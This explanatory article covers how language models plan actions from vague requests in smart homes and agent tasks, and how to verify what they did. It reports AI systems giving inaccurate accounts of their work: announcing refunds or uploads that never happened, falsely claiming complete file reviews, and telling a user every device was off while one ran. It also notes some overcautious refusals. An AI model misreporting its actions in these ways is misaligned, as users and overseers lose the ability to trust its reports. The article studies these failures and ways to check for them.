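# How Language Models Turn Vague Requests into Action Plans, and How to Check What They Did

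## Vague requests, plans, system state and accounts

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. In the last few years, developers have connected these models to household devices, business software and computers, so a person can ask for a result in ordinary words and leave the model to choose the operations. These requests are often vague ("make it cozy", "get this ready for launch"). When the model finishes, it generates an account of what it did, also in ordinary words. The model can choose operations badly, and its account can also be inaccurate, in which case the user may not notice that anything went wrong.

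In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2024) sent OpenAI's GPT-4 the request "help me wind down" with a description of a home that had smart lights, a thermostat, a speaker and a television. GPT-4 wrote that it had dimmed the living room and bedroom lights to a warm color, turned off the lights elsewhere, set the thermostat to 68 degrees, lowered the speaker's volume and switched off the television. Raters liked the reply, and one remarked that the AI understood winding down better than they did. However, the home existed only as a data file, so no device had changed, and the raters were judging a description of a plan.

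### The four things involved

Ordinary speech does not clearly separate four things here. The *request* is the user's four words. The *action plan* is the set or sequence of concrete operations the model chooses to meet the request, in this case a list of devices with a value for each setting. The *state change* is whatever then happens to the system state, meaning the values the system actually holds, such as the brightness of the bedroom lamp or, in other settings, the rows of a database or the files on a disk. The *account* is what the model says in ordinary language about what it did and what is now true. An account is faithful if the records and the system state support every checkable claim in it.

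Someone in the bedroom can check the lamp by looking at it, but people who ask for a refund or a database repair usually can't see the system's state and have only the model's account of what it did to rely on.

GPT-4 produced its plan in a single reply, but many current systems are *agents*, which work in steps. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives nearly the same definition. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as setting a lamp or running a command. The surrounding software, called the harness, performs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. The full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results, is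 the *trajectory*.

### How much a request leaves open

King and colleagues place requests on a spectrum by whether they specify a target (the device to act on), an action, and a trigger (the condition that should start the action). Their three examples all concern a morning at home.

| Request | Target | Action | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "turn on the kitchen light at 8am" | the kitchen light | switch on | 8 a.m. |
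| "lighten up the kitchen in the morning" | something in the kitchen that gives or admits light | make it brighter, by an unstated amount | some point in the morning |
| "help me wake up" | none | none | none |

A simple program can carry out the first request. Most people would understand the second, but a system still has to choose between the ceiling light and the blinds, and between a clock time, sunrise and a motion sensor. The third names only the result that the user wants. The last two are *underspecified requests*: each leaves out at least one of the things to act on, the action to take, or the condition that should trigger it. (A request for something right now, like "help me wind down", needs no trigger, but that one is still silent on target and action.)

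Models have trouble with triggers even when the user states them. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly handled at least 94% of explicit single commands but at most 71% of requests for a lasting rule, such as lighting the hallway whenever a sensor detects motion.

Requests can also be sorted by the information needed to resolve them. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) separates direct commands ("Turn on bedroom light") from indirect ones ("The room is too hot") and ambiguous ones ("I want to relax"). The current state of the devices is enough to decide what to do about a hot room. What helps someone relax depends on the person, so the system shows its plan and waits for approval before it acts. A program can check "Turn on bedroom light" by comparing the lamp with the one correct end state. Because "I want to relax"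 has many correct end states, somebody has to decide what would count before a program can test it.

Requests can also leave out what the model must *not* do, which affects compliance with the intended rules much more than completion of the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 computer tasks, each written in full and in six weakened versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For a file-counting task, the ambiguous goal was a "suitable summary", while the version with the goal missing named the file but no deliverable. Over 20,160 runs with five models and four harnesses, unclear goals cut the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mainly added work, about 66,600 extra tokens (word pieces that the model reads or writes) per run. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance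 with the intended rules by 73.0 points.

Two features of the design inflate these drops. The scoring held agents to rules that some versions of the task never disclosed, and if an agent stopped to ask a question, nobody answered and the run usually counted as unfinished. Still, an agent that doesn't know about a restriction mostly finishes the job anyway, so a check on completion alone would miss any violation.

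### Why a model can fill the gaps

A rule-based assistant has a list of command forms and a list of devices. It can handle "turn on the kitchen light" but not "help me wake up", which fits none of the forms. Users can work around this with hand-written routines. On the service If This Then That, a user can specify that "it's party time" sets certain lights and starts the stereo. King and colleagues cite a count of around 3,000 smart-home routines from that service, with nearly 2 million installations. They argue that the intelligence in these routines is the user's own, because a person worked out in advance what a party requires and the software matches the phrase. The software would not respond to a guest who said "let's get festive". Researchers have also built broader grammars, in which "the blinds are too low" raises the blinds, but these cannot handle "make it cozy in here" either,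 because the right response differs from home to home.

King, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Get ready for a party*, describe the missing ability as inferring what an abstract phrase means and then mapping that meaning to a course of action that fits the setting. Language models can do both because of the text they are trained on. For example, passages about waking up often mention curtains, coffee, alarms and daylight, so a model trained on them associates the activity with those objects, though nobody wrote a rule to connect them. The 2024 paper cites earlier work in which a model trained only on fiction could recognize everyday activities from the objects that people use in them.

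This also explains why names matter. In the 2024 prototype, GPT-4 received a description of the home as structured text, with descriptive labels for rooms, devices and settings. A smart plug can only switch on and off, but the label "humidifier_plug" suggests different uses from "guitar_amp_plug", and the model plans accordingly.

Associations make a plan plausible, but they don't show whether the lamp has power this evening or whether this user hates warm light.

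### Three comparisons

With the four things apart, it is possible to say where a run went wrong. Each of these questions can have the answer "no" while the other two have the answer "yes":

1. Does the plan suit the request? In a home that has only smart lights, a user says "let the guest in"; the hall light comes on at 60% brightness, as planned, and the model reports exactly that.
2. Did execution carry out the plan? An agent sets out to upload five files, two uploads fail, and the agent reports that three arrived.
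3. Does the account match the state? Every setting for winding down takes effect, the thermostat stands at 68, and the model tells the user that it is at 70.

The guest example comes from King and colleagues, whose raters disagreed about the plan. One was satisfied because the system had used the most helpful device available. Another was very unsatisfied and wanted the system to admit that it didn't control any doors. Whether a plan suits a request is therefore partly a matter of taste, at least when the request is vague, but whether the files arrived is a matter of fact.

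Agents often depart from their own plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write a plan, then passed it to a general-purpose loop that did not enforce it. A rule-based program checked whether all the steps it could score appeared in the trajectory in the declared order, with extra actions allowed. On simulated household tasks, 22% to 27% of runs kept to the plan, depending on the model. The range was 12% to 25% on software repairs and 28% to 68% on two sets of web tasks. Many of the departures probably reduced success, because replacing the general loop with software that enforced the plan's structure raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on the household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on the software repairs. A departure need not be a mistake, though, since an agent that learns something halfway through should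 change course. The models tested were not the strongest available, and the rates may differ for stronger ones.

A failed execution and a false account often occur together. *HINTBench* (2026) includes a version of the same upload in which two of five files fail and the agent reports all five as uploaded. Its annotation rules treat the act and the report as separate errors. An agent with read-only access makes one error if it tries to edit a title, and another if it receives a permission error and then says it changed the title. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses *false success* for a run in which the agent says the task is done but the system state shows that it is not. For example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database.

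### Why the account is not a log

Software writes a log entry because an operation took place, whereas a model generates an account as it generates any other text, from the input it has at the time. In the 2024 smart-home prototype, the model wrote the account before the operations took place. The prompt specified one reply containing a status, the device settings and an "explanation", and other software then extracted the settings and executed them. The explanation would have been the same if the thermostat had been offline. The finished Sasha system describes its work to the user after execution, but it describes the action plan without taking a new reading from the devices.

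An agent is in a better position because it receives tool results during the run, but those results can mislead it. In one trace from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a success message that the experimenters had forged. It declared the run finished without checking the order status. A message that the server accepted a command is weaker evidence than an order page that shows the return. A *read-back*, which means reading a value from the system after writing it to confirm that the write took effect, would have exposed the problem.

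On long runs, the model may no longer have the full record. Anthropic describes three common ways to save space: replacing the history with a summary, deleting old tool results, and giving parts of the work to subagents that return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The model may therefore have to write its final account from summaries of the work.

Agents sometimes falsely claim a complete review even when they had room to read every file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files small enough to fit in each model's context window, the text it can take in at once. A program used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened, counting a file even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line of it. In 366 of 1,140 runs, the agent opened every file. In 409 of the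 others it explicitly and falsely claimed a complete review, in 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. A language model sorted the final messages into these groups, so the boundaries between them are slightly imprecise. The agents' tool records showed which claims were false, but a user who reads only the final message cannot reliably tell a true claim of completeness from a false one.

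A model that wrote a plan can't necessarily explain why it chose it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out that an explanation given afterwards is a separate computation, and nothing guarantees that it draws on whatever produced the answer. He planted a sentence in multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favored a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models he tested, the explanations credited the planted sentence in 1.8% of cases or fewer. Eftekharizadeh notes that this omission doesn't prove the explaining computation ignored the sentence, only that a reader could not have learned of its influence from the text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of six frontier models that misjudged authors' ages, found that the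 model that described its own bias most fluently was also the most affected by it. The study concludes that such explanations are best read as "a genre of plausible text generation". Both studies examined reasons for answers rather than reports of actions, so they support the point about accounts only by analogy.

### What a check looks at

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, makes the same distinction, using a flight booking as an example. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

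A *postcondition* is a testable statement that must be true of the system state once an action or task is done. "The television is off" is a postcondition, but "the room is relaxing" only becomes one when someone decides what it means for the lamps and the thermostat. Whoever writes postconditions for a vague request is choosing one interpretation of it, and a different user might have chosen differently.

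Postconditions test only what their author thought of. If the lights dim, the television goes off, and the front door unlocks, every postcondition about the lights and television still holds. A *state diff* shows that the door unlocked, because it lists every value that differs between snapshots taken before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method on copies of workplace software such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each record has a key that identifies it. A key found only in the later snapshot marks an addition, a key found only in the earlier one marks a deletion, and a key found in both with different contents marks a modification. Every change must match something the task called for or be in a field on a short list to ignore, such as timestamps. Any other change counts as a *side effect*, meaning that the request neither asked for it nor needed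 it, and the run fails.

A state diff doesn't show which files an agent read, because reading a file changes nothing. An agent that opened ten files but claims to have read forty leaves the same diff as one that read all forty. That claim can be checked in the trajectory.

Some questions, such as whether a plan for winding down was sensible, have no exact test. For these, developers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model used to assess whether another model's run succeeded. Anthropic notes that such judges are flexible but can give different verdicts on the same material, and that they need calibration against human graders. Advani found that judges also tend to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work is done, which matters especially when a model's account of its work is false.

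## A smart home told to "make it cozy"

In *Get ready for a party* (2023), King and colleagues let a language model control three color lights and a stereo on a smart plug in a researcher's living room. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which they called GPT-3 at the time and GPT-3.5 in their later study. When someone typed "set up for a party", the model turned on the stereo and changed the lights' "effect" setting from "none" to "colorloop", which cycles them through colors. Nobody had written a party routine or trained the model for smart homes.

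### Describing a home in a prompt

King and colleagues described the home to the model in JSON, a format of named values that the software of many smart devices also uses. The description listed the rooms, the devices in each room, the current value of each setting and the room the user was in. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that it was an AI controlling a smart home, gave it this description and the user's command, and asked it to change the devices as appropriate and reply in JSON. The model returned the settings with some values changed, and a short program sent them to the lights and the plug.

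The model could write any setting, which was both useful and risky. King and colleagues suspect it learned "colorloop" from training text about this brand of light. But in response to "make it groovy", it also gave the stereo a "genre" field and set it to "groovy". No such field existed, and the plug could only turn the stereo on or off. In response to "I'm cold", it set the lights to warm white and turned on the stereo, neither of which would warm the room.

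They also tried three requests on three simulated homes, ten times each. Three researchers marked every reply as good (1) or poor (0), with these averages:

| Devices in the home | "Turn on the light" | "Get ready for a party" | "I am tired" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three lights, on or off | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Three lights with color | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Three color lights, two televisions, a speaker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

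In the homes with only lights, the model turned on every light for the party, including the one in the bedroom. It did the same in almost every trial for "I am tired", which doesn't specify whether the person wants to go to bed or has to stay up. In the home with the most devices, "I am tired and I want to sleep" got a perfect score, with only the bedside lamp on, and so did "I am tired and I need to work", with only the living room lights on. So the model could plan for either situation, but "I am tired" alone didn't give it enough information to choose between them. The prompt called for only changed settings, so the model also had no way to point out the ambiguity.

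### A plan and an explanation in one reply

The prototype in the 2024 study gave the model a way to refuse. If no device in the home was relevant to the request, the prompt asked for a reply with the status "failure" and nothing more. Otherwise the model had to return the status "success", the devices with their new settings, and an explanation. For "make it cozy in here", such a reply looks roughly like this, with made-up values and a shortened version of GPT-4's explanation:

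```json
{
  "status": "success",
  "devices": {
    "livingroom": {
      "overhead_light": {"brightness": 0.3, "color": "warm white"},
      "thermostat": {"temperature": 70},
      "smart_speaker": {"volume": 0.2}
    }
  },
  "explanation": "Dimmed the lights, set a comfortable temperature and lowered the speaker volume."
}
```

Only the "devices" part can affect the home. The explanation will usually match it, but it doesn't have to. King and colleagues also tried Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Depending on the version, 19% to 38% of its replies contained no usable settings. Some of those replies described a plan only in words, so a user would have read about changes that the software could not carry out.

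The explanations are often in the past tense, as if the changes had already happened. Users of current products have seen the same problem. Horne (2026), in *Gemini’s rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*, reports that Gemini told smartwatch users it had controlled their lights and air conditioners when nothing had happened. Google says it has fixed the fault.

The 2024 description of the home also left out the current value of each setting, which the 2023 description had included. It gave each setting's name and the type of value it takes, such as a number for brightness. When GPT-4 wrote that it had lowered the speaker's volume, it had no information about how loud the speaker was, so the new value might have been higher than the old one. One rater raised a related concern, asking for a specific volume in case the speaker was already very quiet. Checking whether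 the volume was lowered requires readings from both before and after the change.

For lasting goals, such as "help me save energy", the prompt also listed the home's sensors and asked for a trigger and an action. The trigger is a set of sensor values to wait for, and the action is the settings to apply when they occur. In a home with only lights, GPT-4 answered "help me lower my power bill" with a rule that turns off the lights in any room where the sensors have detected no motion for 15 minutes. Checking the lights right after the reply can't show whether the rule works, because no light should have changed yet. Someone has to check that the system stored the rule, then leave a room empty for 15 minutes and see whether its lights turn off.

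The model inferred what a device is for mainly from its name, which works only if the names are right. If someone moves the bedside lamp to the hall without renaming it, the model will keep treating it as a bedside lamp in its plans, and the stored settings will still match the plan.

### Forty requests in three homes

For the rating study, King and colleagues described three homes with the same rooms and sensors. The first had only smart lights. The second also had a thermostat, a smart speaker and a television, and the third added security devices, a cleaning robot and appliances such as a coffee maker. They wrote 40 underspecified requests, modeled on popular If This Then That routines. Eighteen were for something right away ("make it less stuffy in here") and 22 were for a lasting rule ("keep it humid at night").

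GPT-4 answered every request in every home, producing 120 replies. Twenty raters each judged 30 replies, giving 600 ratings, or five per reply. For each reply, the rater saw a picture of the home, the request, and text from the reply, which the instructions said described what the home did. The rater then chose one of five satisfaction levels and gave a reason. The ratings therefore measure how good a plan sounds to someone who assumes it worked.

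Raters were "very satisfied" in 275 of the 600 cases. King and colleagues also grouped the plans by their average rating and by how much the five raters agreed. Ratings were consistently above average for 47% of plans and consistently below average for 13%, and the raters disagreed on the other 40%.

The raters' favorites included the plan for "help me wind down" and the rule for the power bill. One rater praised the rule for making sensible use of a home that had only lights.

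GPT-4 did badly on the request "Stop cleaning after sunset" in the middle home, which contains nothing that cleans. It could have refused, but it proposed sending the smart speaker a command at sunset to stop the cleaning process, and one rater wrote that "speakers do not clean."

The raters disagreed about the hall light for "let the guest in". A third, neutral rater remarked that a light helps a guest enter but doesn't let anyone in. The raters also disagreed about "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it", for which GPT-4's rule turned the thermostat off whenever the living room was at a comfortable temperature. One rater was very satisfied that the home had understood "need it". Another was unsatisfied because, for them, not needing heating means being out. Neither mentioned that the description has no rule for turning the thermostat back on.

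### Seven ways for a plan to fail

Three researchers read the comments on the 325 ratings below "very satisfied" and sorted the complaints into seven kinds. They labeled the comments independently and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| Failure | Request and GPT-4's plan | Rater's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
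| The home has no suitable device, and the plan uses an unsuitable one | "stop cleaning after sunset": tell the speaker to stop cleaning | Speakers don't clean |
| The home has a suitable device, and the plan leaves it out or the model refuses | "make it less stuffy in here": set the thermostat to 70 degrees | The diffuser would have helped too |
| The plan includes extra devices | "give me some privacy": turn off all lights and audio devices | The lights should stay on |
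| The plan uses a device that doesn't exist | "don't clean when people are here": turn off the cleaning robot when someone moves in the entry | There is no robot |
| The setting is wrong or depends on something unknown | "make it cozy in here": lower the speaker, among other changes | The speaker could end up too quiet |
| The rule relies on a poor choice of sensor | "help me sleep better": a rule that depends on the motion detector | Motion is a bad basis for this |
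| The trigger value is illogical or vague | "turn the heat off when it's hot outside": turn off the heating when the weather is hot | "Hot" needs a definition |

The last example comes from the home with only lights, so GPT-4 also invented the heating system, though the rater objected only to "hot".

Software can catch some of these failures before anything happens. AdaHome, the later system by Lim and colleagues, compares each planned action with a list of the home's devices and their settings, and prompts the model again if something isn't on the list. That check would have stopped the imaginary robot and the "groovy" genre. It would not stop a plan that switches off a real speaker to end the cleaning, because that is a valid action. For most of the other failures in the table, somebody has to decide what the user would have wanted.

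GPT-4's common failures depended on the home. As homes gained devices, GPT-4 invented or misused devices less often, but it more often left out one that raters expected it to use. When the home could meet the request, the most frequent failure was using an extra device. So the main risk in a small home is that the model attempts requests the home can't meet, while in a well-equipped home it is more likely to change too much, which a user may find harder to notice.

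Raters gave the lowest marks to plans that used an unsuitable device when no suitable one existed, and the next lowest to plans with an invented device. King and colleagues call both *false positives*, because the system acted when it should have refused. They measured the association between false positives and ratings with Kendall's tau-b, a statistic that compares plans two at a time and counts how often the one with the false positive has the lower rating. It corrects for ties and runs from -1 to 1, where 0 means no association. The result was -0.42 (p = 0.00000004), a clear association, though plenty of individual plans don't follow it.

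The comments suggest that this is because a plan with one lamp too many still does what the user asked for, whereas a command to a nonexistent robot does nothing, yet the reply presents it as a solution. The rater who most disliked the light for the guest wanted the home to say that it couldn't do the task. Some of the displeasure may have been with the home itself, because a false positive can only occur where the home lacks a suitable device, and an honest refusal would also have left the door unopened.

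### Scoring the choice of devices

Ratings are slow to collect, so the study also scored plans by rule. For each of seven kinds of goal, such as temperature or security, King and colleagues identified the types of device that If This Then That routines use for it, and treated those as relevant. They then computed four numbers for each model:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of requests for which the model made a plan although the home had no relevant device.
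- The *false-negative rate* is the share for which it made no plan although the home had a relevant device.
- *Accuracy* is 1 minus the sum of these two rates.
- *Relevance* is the average balance of relevant and irrelevant devices in the plans, on a scale from -1 to 1.

Accuracy measures only whether the model was right to act or to refuse. If someone asks for coffee in a home with a coffee maker and the model turns on the television, the reply still counts as accurate, because the home had a relevant device and the model did something.

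The relevance score would pick this up. For a single plan it is

relevance = (relevant devices − irrelevant devices) / all devices in the plan

For the request "make it less bright", suppose a plan dims the overhead light, dims a lamp and turns off the speaker. Two of the three devices are relevant and one is not, so the score is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Without the speaker, the plan would score 1. A plan that uses the television when the user wants coffee scores −1. The calculation doesn't include the devices' settings, so a plan that turned both lights up to full brightness would also score 1, despite doing the opposite of what the user asked.

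Here is how the models did in 2023, with the randomness of their output at or near its minimum:

| Model | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

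The false-positive rates understate the problem because they are shares of all requests, including those the home could meet. GPT-3.5 had a rate of 0.33 in a second run with more randomness, so at least a third of the requests must have been impossible. GPT-4's rate of 0.16 could therefore mean that it went ahead with nearly half of the impossible requests. If more than a third of the requests were impossible, that share would be somewhat lower.

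### Later models

Those four models are now several generations old, and later tests show more mixed results on refusals. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models explicit instructions, some of which named a device or function that the home didn't have. The correct reply to those was an error message. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 79% of single invalid instructions but correctly carried out only 47% of single valid ones, so its caution may have made it worse at following valid instructions. When a request contained several instructions, all invalid, GPT-4o never got the whole request right (0%), though it handled many of the parts correctly. Four worked examples in the prompt raised these three figures to 87%, 74% and 62%.

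The hardest requests in that test mixed possible and impossible instructions. Even with worked examples, the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got only 38% of them entirely right. Users most need an accurate account of what was done for these requests, because some of the changes they asked for will have been made and others can't be.

Much of the 2024 prototype's weakness may have come from the single prompt rather than the model. *SMH-Bench* tested newer models in two ways on vague remarks such as "the dining room feels like a steamer". In one, the model got a summary of the home and replied once, much as GPT-4 had. In the other, it worked as an agent and could query the devices before acting. On these requests, 12 of the 13 models did better as agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61% with a single reply and 91% as an agent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73% and 92%.

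*SMH-Bench* scored device changes more strictly than the relevance score did. A simulator compared the final state of the home with the intended one, and a plan that changed any device it should have left alone failed instead of getting a lower score. The benchmark also has an error category for models that act when they should ask, or ask when they should act. This was one of DeepSeek-V3.2's main errors when it had to answer in one reply, and *SMH-Bench* attributes it to acting on too little information.

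### A light instead of coffee

The speaker that was supposed to stop cleaning was an obvious false positive, but a more convincing explanation can make one hard to spot. King and colleagues describe a person in the home whose only devices are lights who says "I'm tired" and adds "I could really use some coffee". They write that the prototype would turn on the overhead light in the entry and explain that this provides "a bright, energizing atmosphere to help you get ready for your coffee".

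If the light comes on, a read-back will confirm it, and a state diff will show only the planned change. The explanation makes no false claim about any device. It sounds sensible because bright light helps people wake up, which is why many people want coffee. But it replaces the goal of having coffee with the goal of getting ready for it, and the phrase "your coffee" suggests that some is on the way.

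A check can expose this only if it starts from the request. Before reading the explanation, the user or a test program can set a postcondition, most obviously that a coffee machine is on. This home has no coffee machine, so no plan can meet the postcondition and the right reply is a refusal. Sasha, the finished system, similarly asks the model whether the home has a device relevant to the request before it plans anything. At that point there is no explanation that could make a bad plan sound good.

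## Seven people in a test home: what the assistant said and what the devices did

The question about relevant devices is the first of five stages in Sasha, which King and colleagues built to replace the prototype's single prompt. They then invited seven people to use Sasha in a room with real devices, where anyone could compare its replies with what the lamps and curtains did.

### "I'm tired" in two homes

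Suppose someone says "I'm tired" in the best equipped of the three homes from the rating study, which has a coffee maker.

1. *Clarify.* The software asks the model whether any device in the home is relevant. The model connects tiredness with coffee and returns "success".
2. *Filter.* The model picks the smallest set of relevant devices, here the coffee maker.
3. *Plan.* The model receives only the filtered devices and assigns their settings, so the coffee maker goes on.
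4. *Execute.* Ordinary software turns the settings into device commands. The model has no part in this.
5. *Feedback.* Sasha describes the plan to the user, who can object in ordinary words. The model then revises the plan, or apologizes and changes nothing if it finds no improvement.

In the home with only lights, the same words will probably fail at the first stage. Sasha then replies that it found nothing relevant and requests more information. If the person adds "I need help waking up", the software runs the first prompt again with that sentence included. The model can now connect waking up with bright light, and the later stages choose and set the lights. If the person asks for coffee instead, Sasha refuses.

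"Clarify" is a slightly misleading name, because Sasha asks for more information only when the model finds no relevant device. "I'm tired" is just as ambiguous in the home with the coffee maker, since the person may want to go to bed, but Sasha goes ahead with its plan without asking.

### Fewer absurd plans, more refusals

King and colleagues ran the stages on the same 40 requests and three homes. They also did an *ablation*, merging or isolating stages to see which ones mattered. The first row below gives GPT-4's scores with the single prompt, and the other rows give changes from those scores.

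| Version | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompt | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Clarify and filter in one step | -0.12 | +0.03 | +0.10 | |
| Clarify alone, with devices and settings | -0.15 | +0.07 | +0.08 | |
| Clarify alone, with device names only | -0.15 | +0.04 | +0.11 | |
| Clarify, filter and plan in turn | -0.15 | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.01 |

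At these rates, over 120 combinations of request and home, the single prompt produced a plan for about 19 requests that the home couldn't meet, and the full chain did so for about one. But the full chain also refused about five requests that the home could have met, while the single prompt refused none.

The gain in accuracy came from the first stage. Filtering barely changed the relevance score, so it did little to reduce extra devices, which were the most common failure in homes that could meet the request. The chain was also slower, averaging 14.8 seconds per reply compared with 9.5.

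Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase, and nothing in the home has changed. An absurd plan changes devices and comes with a plausible explanation. King and colleagues warn that this is riskier in a home with smart locks. But they note that ordinary assistants already reject most requests that don't fit their command forms, so a very cautious system would give up much of what the language model adds.

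The first stage's benefit also depends on the mix of requests. Many of the 40 requests were impossible in the home with only lights, so the first stage had many absurd plans to prevent. A household that mostly asks for possible things would benefit less and get just as many needless refusals.

### The test home

The test home was a large lab with smart lights, curtains, a coffee pot, a kettle, a fan, a television, and a speaker with five genres of music. It also had a "cleaning robot" that couldn't clean, but a light shone on it when Sasha turned it on.

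Each participant acted out coming home, a morning routine and a party, then scenes from their own life. All devices were off at the start of each scene. Participants phrased requests however they liked, and a researcher typed them in. Participants kept making requests until they felt the room suited the goal. The sessions covered only requests for immediate action.

Sasha handled some long requests well. One man wanted to have coffee at the dining table and look outside, and Sasha turned on the coffee machine, opened the dining room curtains and adjusted the light there.

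The seven participants gave 198 commands, about three per goal. They used feedback to change a plan roughly 53 times (a rate of 0.27). Sasha rejected about a dozen commands (0.06). King and colleagues counted every rejection as a false negative, including "Is it raining outside?", which Sasha couldn't answer without internet access, so the rate of wrong refusals was somewhat lower than 0.06. They did not report a matching rate of false positives, so the study doesn't show whether the trade-off between the two errors was worthwhile in use.

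Nor did they report how often Sasha's descriptions were false. That evidence comes from individual exchanges.

### "All devices have been turned off"

In the morning scene, one participant told Sasha she was heading out and asked it to "please make sure everything is turned off". Sasha replied that all devices were off, but the cleaning robot was still on. The participant asked whether something would malfunction while she was gone, and said she'd want that turned off.

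She had asked for everything to be off, which is a clear postcondition. Sasha's plan did not meet it, and Sasha's account of the result was false. King and colleagues present this as a difference in taste, because another participant was pleased when Sasha started the robot as he left for work, but he had only said he was leaving and had not asked for anything to be off.

The scene had started with the robot off, so an earlier command had presumably turned it on. Sasha kept no memory between commands, apart from feedback on what it had just done. King and colleagues mention that some feedback corrected plans that, like this one, left out a device an earlier command had set. They don't say which stage dropped the robot here. If the filter did, the robot was never on the planner's list, and "all devices" may have been true of every device on that list.

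A state diff would have missed this error because it lists only changes, and the robot was on both before and after the command. A read-back of the devices in the plan would have missed it too. The check has to read the power setting of every device in the home.

Such gaps are easier to notice when the assistant gives a more specific account of what it did. When another participant said she was going to bed, Sasha reported turning off the lights and television in the living room and entry. The plan was incomplete in much the same way, but Sasha's response named the rooms it covered. The participant said the kitchen light had to go off too, and Sasha added it.

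### The reading lamp and the robot

A participant asked for "a cooler tone" on the reading lamp, and Sasha made it deep blue. She laughed and said that was too cool, so Sasha changed it to deep red. She found that a little too red, so Sasha reduced the red and added some green and blue. The participant called the result "a little pink".

As far as the transcript shows, each reply described the lamp correctly, so a read-back would have passed every time. The model's mistake was to treat "cool" and "warm" as saturated colors, when people who ask for cooler light from a reading lamp usually mean a bluer white. A postcondition such as "the lamp is bluer than before" would also have accepted deep blue, so a useful one would have to require white light.

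In the party scene, a participant said that a friend had thrown up in the kitchen. Sasha turned the kitchen light to full brightness and reported that it had activated the robot to clean up the mess. The participant liked that Sasha had linked the mess to the robot, but pointed out that such a robot can't clean vomit and would spread it around.

Here too the stored settings would have matched the plan. It was true that the assistant "activated the cleaning robot", but no setting records whether that was enough "to clean up the mess", so someone would have to look at the floor to check. The description of the home gave the model the robot's name and controls, but didn't say which messes it could handle.

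### Why the planner couldn't know

Like the prototype, Sasha plans without the devices' current values, a limit that King and colleagues acknowledge. If two homes were identical except that the robot was running in one, Sasha's prompts would be the same in both, so nothing in the model's input could make its replies differ. "All devices are off" would be true only in the home where the robot was not running.

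Such a planner can still report the settings it chose, and the report will be right if the commands succeed, but it has no basis for statements about devices it left alone. Its plans are also worse. King and colleagues give the example of "light it up a bit". With its randomness set to zero, the model will assign the same brightness every time, so a person who repeats the request because the room is still too dark will see no change.

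Putting the current values in the prompt solves this problem for the plan. An accurate account of what the devices did requires reading the values again after execution, because a command can fail.

### Systems that read the state

*SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) had already described an agent that could look up device values before acting. The agent had separate tools for reading a device's attributes and sending commands, and the model received error messages so that it could correct faulty commands. On 50 tasks, it succeeded about 75% of the time with GPT-4, against 30% for simpler systems. Most tasks were scored by checking the stored device states afterwards. One of the simpler systems was Sasha without its clarify and feedback stages, which needed a person, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full version of Sasha.

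SAGE misunderstood some vague requests even though it could read the devices' state. With GPT-4, it failed nine tasks in all three runs, and in six of them it misunderstood commands that Rivkin and colleagues describe as somewhat vague. They also found that letting SAGE ask the user questions could make it overcautious, so that it asked when it could have looked up the answer.

A model can also misuse the devices' current state when it is given it. HomeBench puts every device's current values in the prompt. An example reproduced in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) includes a bedroom light that is on at brightness 65, in a range from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues describe one error in which a user wanted a media player's volume lowered by 3 percent from 28. GPT-4o set it to 20, but the expected answer was 25. In another error, GPT-4o rejected a request to set a bedroom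 light to 50 percent, apparently because the light was off.

Li and colleagues also tried to shorten the prompt by retrieving only the rooms that seemed relevant, much as Sasha filters devices. The search often picked the wrong rooms. The model they tested then did worse on valid instructions and better on invalid ones, since a device missing from the prompt looks the same to the model as one missing from the home.

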